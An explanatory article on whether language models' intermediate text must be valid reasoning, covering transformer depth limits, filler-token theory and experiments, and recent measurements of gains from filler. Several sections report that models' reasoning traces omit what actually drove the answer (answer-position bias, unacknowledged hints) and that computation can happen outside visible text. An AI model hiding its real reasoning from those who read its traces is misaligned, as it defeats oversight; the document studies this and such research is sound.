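# Filler tokens and the content of reasoning chains: whether a language model's intermediate text must be valid argument, and how reinforcement training shapes it

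## What intermediate text is, and four things it can fail to be

Intermediate text is any text that a language model writes or receives between a question and the final answer. It can be a worked solution, a plan, a row of dots or a copy of the question. Language models answer many hard questions more accurately when they have such text before the answer, and reasoning models now write pages of it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsettled debate over whether the content of this text contributes to the computation or is largely decorative. The debate matters in practice because people read the text both to check solutions and to watch for unwanted behaviour, and these two uses rest on different assumptions about it.

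### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and computes which token is likely to come next. A token is a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes the steps. The model converts each token into a string of numbers, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's results. The numbers for one token position at one layer are called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last position and top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which held about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It then adds one of these tokens to the end of the text and repeats the process with the longer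 text. Each run of the network is called a forward pass, and the passes continue until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Each layer processes all positions in parallel. Attention lets each position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, but only, as He and colleagues point out, on those from the layer below. Within one forward pass, information can therefore go through no more sequential steps than the network has layers. A longer text adds more hidden states at each layer but does not add layers. To get more sequential steps, the model has to write a token and read it back as input.

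Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 4 boxes of 6 and sells 9. If the model answers at once, it has to multiply and subtract within one forward pass. If it first writes "4 × 6 = 24", it gets the 24 back as input at the bottom layer and only has to subtract. With numbers this small, a large model can probably manage without the written step, which is why intermediate text is so hard to interpret.

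Intermediate text that reasons step by step is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models largely by rewarding correct final answers. For R1-Zero, one of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a prescribed layout, with no constraint on the reasoning itself.

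Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thought" because these words imply that the text resembles the steps a person takes to solve the problem, and that it gives the user insight into the model. The term "intermediate text" avoids both implications. They add that training on final answers does not guarantee that the text is correct. A trace is a single piece of intermediate text, such as one worked solution.

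### One answer, five traces

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to the pen problem, 15, after each of these traces:

- a valid derivation: "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15."
- a derivation with two errors that cancel: "4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 15." The product is two too high, and the difference is two too low.
- a row of dots
- the question, repeated word for word
- a swapped trace, meaning a well-formed trace from a different problem: "3 × 7 = 21. 21 + 5 = 26."

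Filler tokens are text with no content relevant to the question, and dots are the standard example. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) also counts a repeated question as filler, since copying takes little computation.

A trace is valid if each step is correct and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. It is sufficient if a reader given only the problem and the trace could reach the answer. It is causally important to the extent that altering or removing it changes the model's answer. It is faithful if it accurately describes the computation, or the reasons, behind the answer.

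| Text before the answer 15 | Validity | Sufficiency | Causal importance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | Yes | Yes | Unknown from the text | Unknown from the text |
| Cancelling errors | No | Only if the reader copies the last line | Unknown from the text | Unknown from the text, but doubtful |
| Dots | No steps to judge | No | Unknown from the text | No |
| Repeated question | No steps to judge | No, though some tests would pass it | Unknown from the text | No |
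| Swapped trace | No | No | Unknown from the text | No |

Validity is the easiest of the four to judge, since anyone who can do the sums can check it. The arithmetic in the swapped trace is correct, but the trace is invalid because it uses 3, 7 and 5, which don't appear in the pen problem. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of evaluation criteria, uses "coherence" to mean that earlier steps supply whatever a later step needs. The survey also warns that such judgements are partly subjective. Two groups of annotators disagreed on whether a step as trivial as "a part of something is present in that something" was necessary. Long traces are even harder to judge. Kambhampati and colleagues observe that DeepSeek's R1 writes pages even for small problems, and that nobody has a clear way to verify them.

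Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy on final answers reveals little about how a model reached its solution, and they propose validity and faithfulness as separate targets for evaluation.

Sufficiency is harder to test, because a reader who can solve the pen problem alone will reach 15 whatever the trace contains. A sufficient trace must itself supply the way to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) delete the final answer wherever it occurs in the trace and give the remainder to a second model, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

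The valid derivation should pass, since "24 − 9" gives 15 with or without the question. In the other derivation, a reader who works out "26 − 9" gets 17, so the trace is sufficient only for someone who copies its last line. The swapped trace leads to 26, and the dots don't lead to any answer. The repeated question would pass the test because it brings the question back, although it doesn't help the reader answer it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is permissive and that a trace can score well without every necessary step.

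All five entries in the column for causal importance are the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls this property necessity and notes that it "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Someone has to change the trace and observe the effect on the answer. The valid derivation had no causal importance if the model still answers 15 after an experimenter deletes it, while the meaningless dots had some if deleting them changes the answer to 17. Causal importance also depends on the model, so the same derivation may matter to a small model and not to a large one.

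Yu and colleagues express the contrast between causal importance and sufficiency in terms of independence. A trace has no causal importance if, for a fixed question, the answer does not depend on it. A trace is sufficient if, once it is fixed, the question adds no information about the answer. A trace can have either property without the other. A derivation that anyone can check may play no part in producing the answer, while an answer may depend heavily on steps too vague for an outsider to follow.

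Faithfulness is the hardest to establish. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Readers still respond to plausibility. In a study by Palod and colleagues, described by Kambhampati and colleagues, people who saw the intermediate text or a summary of it were more likely to accept incorrect answers than people who saw only the answer.

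Even the valid derivation may fail this test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features inside the network worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That description is valid, and a reader could follow it to get 95, but it omits the lookup.

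The cancelling errors suggest that the trace may be unfaithful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Arcuschin and colleagues documented this pattern in real models. Some computation outside the written steps must have produced the 13, and the same is probably true of the 15 that follows "26 − 9". But the model may simply have miscalculated, and a trace that recorded two real errors would be faithful but invalid. The last three traces don't show how the model got 15, and Pfau and colleagues treat filler tokens as a limit case of unfaithfulness.

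Papers define these properties differently. Barez and colleagues count causal importance as part of faithfulness, along with completeness, which requires a trace to include every critical cause. Jia and colleagues define faithfulness as a combination of sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Two papers that report on "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation is an approximation and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

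### Early results and early doubts

Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, in the prompt, and the model followed the same format on new questions without further training. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. The method did not help small models, which produced fluent but illogical chains of thought and often scored lower than they did without the method.

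The same paper includes an early test of why the method works. With LaMDA, a smaller Google model, the worked examples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy was only 6.4% when the examples had dots in place of steps, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the gain and that the written steps were useful in themselves, at least for a model that had only seen examples in a prompt.

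Wei and colleagues also read the traces behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA and found correct reasoning in all but one or two (the main text and the appendix give different counts). One exception was a question about 36 penguins, of which a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The trace works out that 12 penguins leave each time, then gives 12 as the number remaining without subtracting. The answer is right only because the last third is also 12. Such accidents are rare when the model has to produce a number, but the researchers judged them much more likely in multiple-choice questions. Among 50 wrong answers, 46% came with traces that were correct apart from minor mistakes.

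A year later, Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), found traces that omitted the factor that had determined the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the experimenters rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the position.

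Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered reasoning traces by cutting them short, adding mistakes, rewording them or replacing them with dots. They found that a model relied heavily on its trace for some tasks and hardly at all for others. They also pointed out that a trace can come before an answer without causing it.

Doubts about faithfulness remain for reasoning models. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer into the prompt as a hint, and Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and Barez and colleagues relay a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026)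 cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did.

A model can give a misleading account of how it reached a correct answer, or arrive at the right number of penguins by accident. A single lucky answer is therefore little evidence of which of the four properties a correct answer requires. It is harder to determine whether a model can reliably answer a whole class of questions after text that is invalid, insufficient or empty.

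## Why tokens without meaning can still add computation

Dots can't express an argument, so they are the simplest way to test what extra tokens contribute apart from their content. Each dot adds computation by giving the network another hidden state at every layer. But dots don't add layers, which limits the problems on which they can replace written reasoning.

### Width and depth

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compares dummy tokens with generated tokens in terms of the computation's width and depth. A text of K tokens gives the network K hidden states at each of its L layers, so the computation has width K and depth L. Appending M dummy tokens increases the width to K + M but leaves the depth at L. If the model instead writes M tokens one at a time and reads each one back, the depth grows to roughly M × L, because each token is produced by a pass through all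 L layers before it re-enters at the first.

If a 4-layer network reads a 10-token question followed by 20 dots, it computes 30 hidden states per layer instead of 10, but no chain of operations passes through more than 4 layers. If the network writes the 20 extra tokens itself, it still computes 30 hidden states per layer, but the longest chain passes through about 80 layers.

Attention at each layer reads only from the layer below, so the lower layers at one dot can't use a result that first appeared at layer 4 of the previous dot. A result can return to the bottom layer only through the token itself, and a dot can't carry it because the token is the same whatever the result was.

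In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on how many elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm comes from attention, which sums over T positions, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Doubling the length of the text raises the limit by only 20 operations. At the model's maximum length, the limit is 11,662, of which the length of the text accounts for 340.

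Almost all of this depth comes from the layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a similar measure has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Architectures that feed hidden states back into the network could increase depth greatly, since a model could then take further steps without writing anything.

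### What a fixed number of layers can solve

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a class called TC0 for problems that need width but little depth. It is defined using Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with the same number of layers for every input length n and a number of gates that is polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

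In plain words, TC0 contains the problems that a very large team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, with everyone in a round working at the same time. Counting and multiplication are both in TC0, so the pen problem is too.

A transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in TC0, because it has a fixed number of layers and a few layers of gates can imitate the sums and products within each one. Pfau and colleagues point out that adding a polynomial number of filler tokens doesn't change this limit. Suppose the circuit for an input of length N has N² gates. Adding n³ dots to a question of n tokens makes the input about n³ tokens long, so the circuit has about n⁶ gates. That is still a fixed power of n, and the circuit has as many layers as before.

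The argument fails for a chain of thought, because each forward pass needs the token that the previous pass produced. A circuit that simulates t passes must stack t copies of the original circuit, so its number of layers grows with t.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how far a transformer can go beyond TC0 depends on how many tokens it writes before answering. For an input of length n, about log n written tokens add little, if anything. With about n tokens, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) similarly show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers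 to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that T written tokens are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. One can picture the model writing the value of one gate per token.

Five cups stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them. The task is to find their final order. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track the current order, and a transformer can do the same by writing it down after each instruction. A transformer of fixed depth probably can't solve the problem for lists of every length without written steps. This claim depends on a widely held conjecture that the problem lies outside TC0. Claims about other standard examples, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network, depend on similar conjectures.

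The theorems also describe inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, whereas real models have finite inputs and sometimes more than 100 layers. In the cups example, one can merge the instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 instructions take only 10 rounds. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, cite a proof by Liu and colleagues that a depth of about log n is enough for every finite automaton, where n is the input length. A deep model might therefore have enough layers to follow a long list of instructions without writing anything. No comparable shortcut is known for evaluating an arbitrary circuit.

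Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on four tasks. Addition with remainders is in TC0, and one layer was enough to learn whether a sum is odd. The other three tasks were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating circuits. Without a chain of thought, models needed many layers for these three tasks or failed altogether. With a chain of thought, a few layers were enough.

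### Trying every combination at once

Even on problems in TC0, a transformer may not be able to do enough work in parallel. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a layer makes about n² comparisons on n tokens. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that this limits a transformer's parallel work to a quadratic amount, and some problems in TC0 may need n³ or more.

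We can describe such problems by their quantifier depth, which is the number of quantifiers (expressions such as "there is" or "for every") that have to sit inside one another to state the problem. "Is there a 7 in the list?" has depth one, "Are there two numbers in the list that add up to 10?" has depth two, and the same question about three numbers has depth three. Pfau and colleagues argue that nᵏ filler tokens make a problem of quantifier depth k solvable, because each filler position can stand for one choice of the k values.

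Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, give a construction that does this. With a list of 4 numbers and two variables, i and j, there are 4² = 16 possible pairs of positions, so the model gets 16 dots, numbered from 0 to 15. The model finds each dot's pair by dividing the dot's number by 4. For dot 9, this gives 2 with a remainder of 1, so it stands for j = 2 and i = 1, with positions in the list numbered from 0. The model then uses attention to fetch the numbers at those two positions and checks whether they add up to 10. It does this for all 16 dots at the same time.

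The model evaluates the quantifiers next. To decide whether "there is" a suitable j for a given i, a dot attends to the four dots that share this i and averages their results, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If at least one is true, the average is at least 1/4, so a threshold of 1/8 separates "at least one" from "none". For "every j", the threshold is 7/8, because three true results out of four average only 3/4. Adding variables requires more dots. A more deeply nested formula needs more layers, since each further step in the formula takes another layer.

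The number of dots grows quickly. A list of 100 numbers and three variables would take a million of them.

### The 3SUM experiment

Pfau and colleagues wanted a task just beyond what pairwise comparison can solve, so they chose a version of 3SUM. The task is to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero. Each digit position is added separately, keeping only the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as 0. One of their example lists is A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27.

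Adding the strings in pairs and looking for a third string that brings the total to 00 is quicker than checking every group of three.

| Pair | Sum | String needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "true" because B, C and D add up to 00, and this group appears three times in the table. The method suits filler because no row depends on any other. At each of six dots, the network can add one pair in one layer and look for the missing string in the next. The position that produces the answer then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 strings has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, but it takes the same few layers. Because attention finds the third string, about n² dots are enough for a problem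 with three quantifiers.

The researchers trained a small Llama-type model from scratch, with 34 million parameters and 4 layers, on 10 million examples. Half of the training sequences had written pair sums before the answer, and the other half had dots instead. A comparison model was trained to answer immediately and made five times as many passes through its data. With lists of 6 three-digit strings, training succeeded with or without dots. With lists of 12, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing. Longer strings had a similar effect. When the strings had six digits, a gap appeared on lists of only 8.

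To test whether the dots contributed to the computation, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the method above, since the model had about n² dots for only about n²/2 pairs. On a version of the task easy enough to solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for full accuracy. Later studies have examined the hidden states above filler tokens much more closely.

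The 66% is what training achieved without dots, which may be less than the network could express. Pfau and colleagues give a rough calculation, taken from Sanford and colleagues, that even a transformer with 10 million parameters might handle lists of up to 10,000 without filler, though they consider this bound unrealistically loose. Their set-up was also easier than ordinary text, because the inputs were ready-made vectors with extra information about each string's position.

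Their other task, 2SUM-Transform, shows a different use for filler. The model has to count the pairs of digits that add to zero modulo 10, which a transformer can normally do in one forward pass. But the researchers shift every digit by an offset, and only the last token of the input reveals which of ten sets of offsets they used. The digits 3 and 7 make a pair, but after shifts of 4 and 9 they appear as 7 and 6. Since a position can attend only to earlier positions, the network can't undo the shifts as it processes the digits. Filler after the last token provides positions from which it can attend to both the digits and the offsets. The researchers compare this to a question at the end of a long document.

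The filler in this task repeated the shifted input, interspersed with dots. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with a chain of thought that wrote out the original digits, and 78.7% with no intermediate text. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. Filler provided about 90% of the benefit of the written steps.

### Teaching a model to use filler

The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training data spelled out the pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler sequences alone, with lists of 14 strings, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as with no filler. A single "true" or "false" at the end gives the network very little information about what to compute above each of nearly 200 dots. The written pair sums provide dense supervision, meaning a target at every position. They are also parallelizable. Each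 sum depends only on the input, so the network can learn to compute it whether or not the earlier sums are present.

Ordinary worked solutions don't have this property. To imitate them, the researchers wrote "instance-adaptive" chains of thought, in which earlier results determine what comes next. For the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the chain first looks for groups whose first digits add up to zero modulo 10, and it adds the second digits only for those groups. A, B and C qualify (1 + 7 + 2 = 10), but their second digits give 2, so the chain rejects the group. B, C and D qualify too, and their second digits also add up to zero. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of such chains and filler sequences did no better with filler than without any intermediate text. The ninth scored over 95%, but it still reached 93% when the researchers removed nine-tenths of the dots,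 so it had hardly used them.

Goyal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty a year earlier with ordinary language tasks. They added a new "pause" token to the vocabulary of models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they inserted the token at random in 10% of positions. During finetuning, the shorter training on a particular task, they put 10 or 50 copies between the question and the answer. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, which asks for a passage that answers a question, and by 8 points on CommonsenseQA. On the math problems of GSM8K, it rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

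When pause tokens appeared only in finetuning, the gains were smaller and less frequent, and the GSM8K score fell. Plain full stops didn't help a normally trained model, which agrees with the tests by Lanham and colleagues. More pauses weren't always better. On GSM8K, 10 worked best, and 50 brought accuracy back to the baseline. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, so it can't make full use of a delay later.

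London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, and found that the results depended heavily on supervision. With feedback on the final answer alone, no version did better than chance at any length. They then trained the model to predict at each pause token whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. For 1011 the targets are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. With these targets, the model with pause tokens did best. A model without pause tokens, trained with different hints, fell to chance at 100 bits because only its last position could attend to the whole string. Without that restriction, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, so part of the benefit of pause tokens comes from letting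 more positions attend to the whole input.

Training a large model to use filler has proved difficult too. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) rewarded the open-weight model Qwen3-235B for correct answers after filler. On multiplication, the model soon favoured certain kinds of filler, such as the names of colours and fruits, but neither this training nor finetuning on examples produced a benefit that lasted at test time. Pfau and colleagues expected the language models of 2024 to gain little from filler because they lacked suitable training data. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that several large models now gain from filler without special training, so dense supervision can't be the only way to acquire the ability.

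### The exact power of filler

Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler lets transformers solve every problem in TC0 or only some of them. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve all the problems in TC0 and no others. Every problem in TC0 can be described using "there is", "for every" and a quantifier for majorities, and their construction with nᵏ dots can evaluate any such description.

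London and Kanade reach the same result by another route. They let each filler token stand for a gate or a wire in a circuit, and use two transformer layers to carry out one circuit layer. They also find that whether filler is necessary depends on the precision of the network's numbers. If each number has a fixed number of bits, transformers with filler can solve every problem in AC0, the smaller class that results from removing majority gates. Transformers without filler can't solve all of them, because a circuit whose size is one particular power of n can imitate any such transformer, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits.

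This proof allows the network's parameters to vary freely with input length. Under stricter rules, London and Kanade could separate the two kinds of transformer only for a given number of layers and with more than a polynomial number of filler tokens. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, they could not prove that filler adds anything, because too little is known about which problems are hard for TC0 circuits. The belief that filler helps such transformers rests on experiments like 3SUM and on conjecture.

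Svete and colleagues found that these results hold for different kinds of attention and sizes of hidden state, but depend on precision and depth. Depth matters even within AC0, where London and Kanade show that, for any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower model can't solve with any polynomial number of filler tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal also consider adding depth through looping, in which the model runs a block of its layers several times before it produces a token. With filler and about log n repetitions, a transformer can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected. With more repetitions, it can solve more of the problems in NC, the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve very quickly. If standard conjectures hold, a chain of thought is more powerful still, but it is slow because the model has to produce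 its tokens one after another.

All of these theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The number of tokens can also be impractical. London and Kanade note that a task may require orders of magnitude more filler than input.

### Problems in which each step needs the last

*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post about the work of Pfau and colleagues, compares filler to enlarging a network's layers and chain of thought to adding new ones. A commenter gives the example of asking when Obama's wife was born. The network has to identify Michelle Obama before it can look up her date of birth, so the layers that handle the marriage must come before those that handle the date. The commenter reports that models do about as badly on such questions with dots as with no intermediate text, and much better when they can write the name first.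 The test was informal and has no published figures, but the result is what the theory would predict for a model that has enough positions but too few layers.

It can be hard to tell which problems are serial. When a second step depends on the first, a network can sometimes compute the second step for every possible result of the first, then keep only the one it needs. The post mentions this trick, which uses more width to reduce the depth needed. Another commenter adds that filler might let the network do in three layers a step that would otherwise take more, which leaves layers free for later steps. Dots may therefore help with some tasks that look sequential to a person, as long as the steps of the shortest method fit into the network's layers.

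Past that point, a standard transformer can carry intermediate results back to its bottom layer only through the tokens it writes. Those tokens have to record the results in a form the model can use, but the proofs don't require them to be in English or to form steps that a reader would accept as valid. A model can thus solve a parallel problem after text with no content, if it has learned to use the extra positions. For a long serial problem, it needs text that changes with the computation, so dots can't work, but text that no reader could follow could still work.

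## What present models gain from filler tokens

Pfau and colleagues had to train their network specially to use dots. Ordinary language models of the time gained almost nothing from filler. But many models released since 2024 answer more questions correctly when meaningless text comes between the question and the answer, though written reasoning still helps them far more.

### The tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more tokens to compute on. They replaced Claude's chains of thought with strings of dots, increasing the length in steps of five tokens from zero to that of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise with the added dots. A rise would have suggested that the model did useful work that its written steps didn't show.

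Sachan ran similar tests that year but had the models write the filler themselves, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet. As Pfau and colleagues report, neither study found any benefit for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. But filler raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K word problems by about 10 percentage points, and a different prompt gave a similar gain. Filler made no difference on number sequences, and no clear difference on addition or finding greatest common divisors. Theory would suggest the opposite pattern, because a network can test many candidate divisors in parallel, while a word problem usually has to be solved one step at a time.

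### Gains without special training

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt reported that many newer models do benefit from filler tokens or repeats of the problem. The prompt included ten example problems with their answers and told each model to answer a math problem immediately with only a number. Greenblatt followed the problem with nothing, with filler that counted from 1 up to some number, or with more copies of the problem. For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model could not write out any reasoning first.

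Greenblatt used two sets of problems. The first contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about two-thirds of them from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle schools. In one problem, the solver must count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5 and the next has 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Greenblatt avoided better-known contests because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized them. The second set contains computer-generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99.

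Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the 907 competition problems without filler and 51.0% when the filler counted to 300, a gain of about 53 problems. Because both scores came from the same problems, Greenblatt could use a paired test, which compares the two results problem by problem. By that test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large is about 4 in 10 million. If the scores had come from separate sets of problems, it would be about 1 in 75. The paired test gives a much lower probability because a model tends to get the same problems right both times.

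On arithmetic, the gains were larger:

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
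| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen tokens. Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% on arithmetic with a count to 30 and 55.5% with a count to 1,000. The kind of filler made little difference for this model. On the competition problems, it scored 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 showed no measurable gain from filler or from copies on either set. GPT-4's flat scores suggest that its gain on GSM8K in 2023 was peculiar to that test. Some moderately capable models benefited from copies but not clearly from filler. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% on the competition problems with five copies, but only to 32.7% with filler, a gain that could be due to chance. The earliest model to show a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which rose from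 19.2% to 21.9% with five copies. It dates from early 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before these tests detected it.

Gemini 3 Pro's fall on arithmetic is odd, since copies helped it there and filler raised its score on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. The fall may be an artefact of the scoring. Users can't switch off this model's reasoning, so *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a workaround that counts an answer as wrong if the model returns reasoning with it. Some amounts of filler make Gemini models return reasoning much more often. If counting to 100 did so on arithmetic, the scoring would have marked many correct answers wrong, but nothing published confirms this.

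In the 2026 post, Greenblatt also tested questions that require one fact to find another, which dots hadn't seemed to help with in the informal test about Obama's wife. One example is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. On two-step questions, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 34%, but Opus 4 rose only from 5% to 7%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

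These results are compatible with the limit on depth, since filler may let a model complete each step in fewer layers. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because there is a small chance that the model produced reasoning text that the interface didn't return. The Opus 4 figures don't have this problem.

### Does filler only change how the model reads the prompt?

Telling a model that it has "extra space to process the problem" might make a careful answer more likely, even if the model does no computation over the filler tokens. A reader raised this objection with Greenblatt, who responded by testing variations of the prompt on the competition problems. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the original prompt and filler, 50.4% without the sentence that explained the filler, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". It scored 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler but contained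 none, almost the same as the 45.2% it scored with neither. The gain therefore depends on the tokens themselves and hardly at all on how the prompt describes them.

Moving the filler also tests whether it helps by setting a tone. Filler placed before the question could still set a tone, but it can't contribute to any work on the question, because a position can attend only to earlier positions. Baherwani and colleagues had Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers, with the word "pause" repeated as filler. Accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler after the question and 73.4% with filler before it. On arithmetic, the corresponding figures were 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%. *Reading Between the Dots* likewise found no gain from filler before the question in two open-weight models.

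The position test is not decisive, because text just before the answer might affect the tone more than text further back. But its result agrees with the results of varying the wording, and together they make this explanation unlikely for Opus 4.5.

Results for other models are less clear. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time without filler, but its accuracy fell to about zero after a list of animals or fruits. With this filler, the model produced very long outputs instead of replying with just a number.

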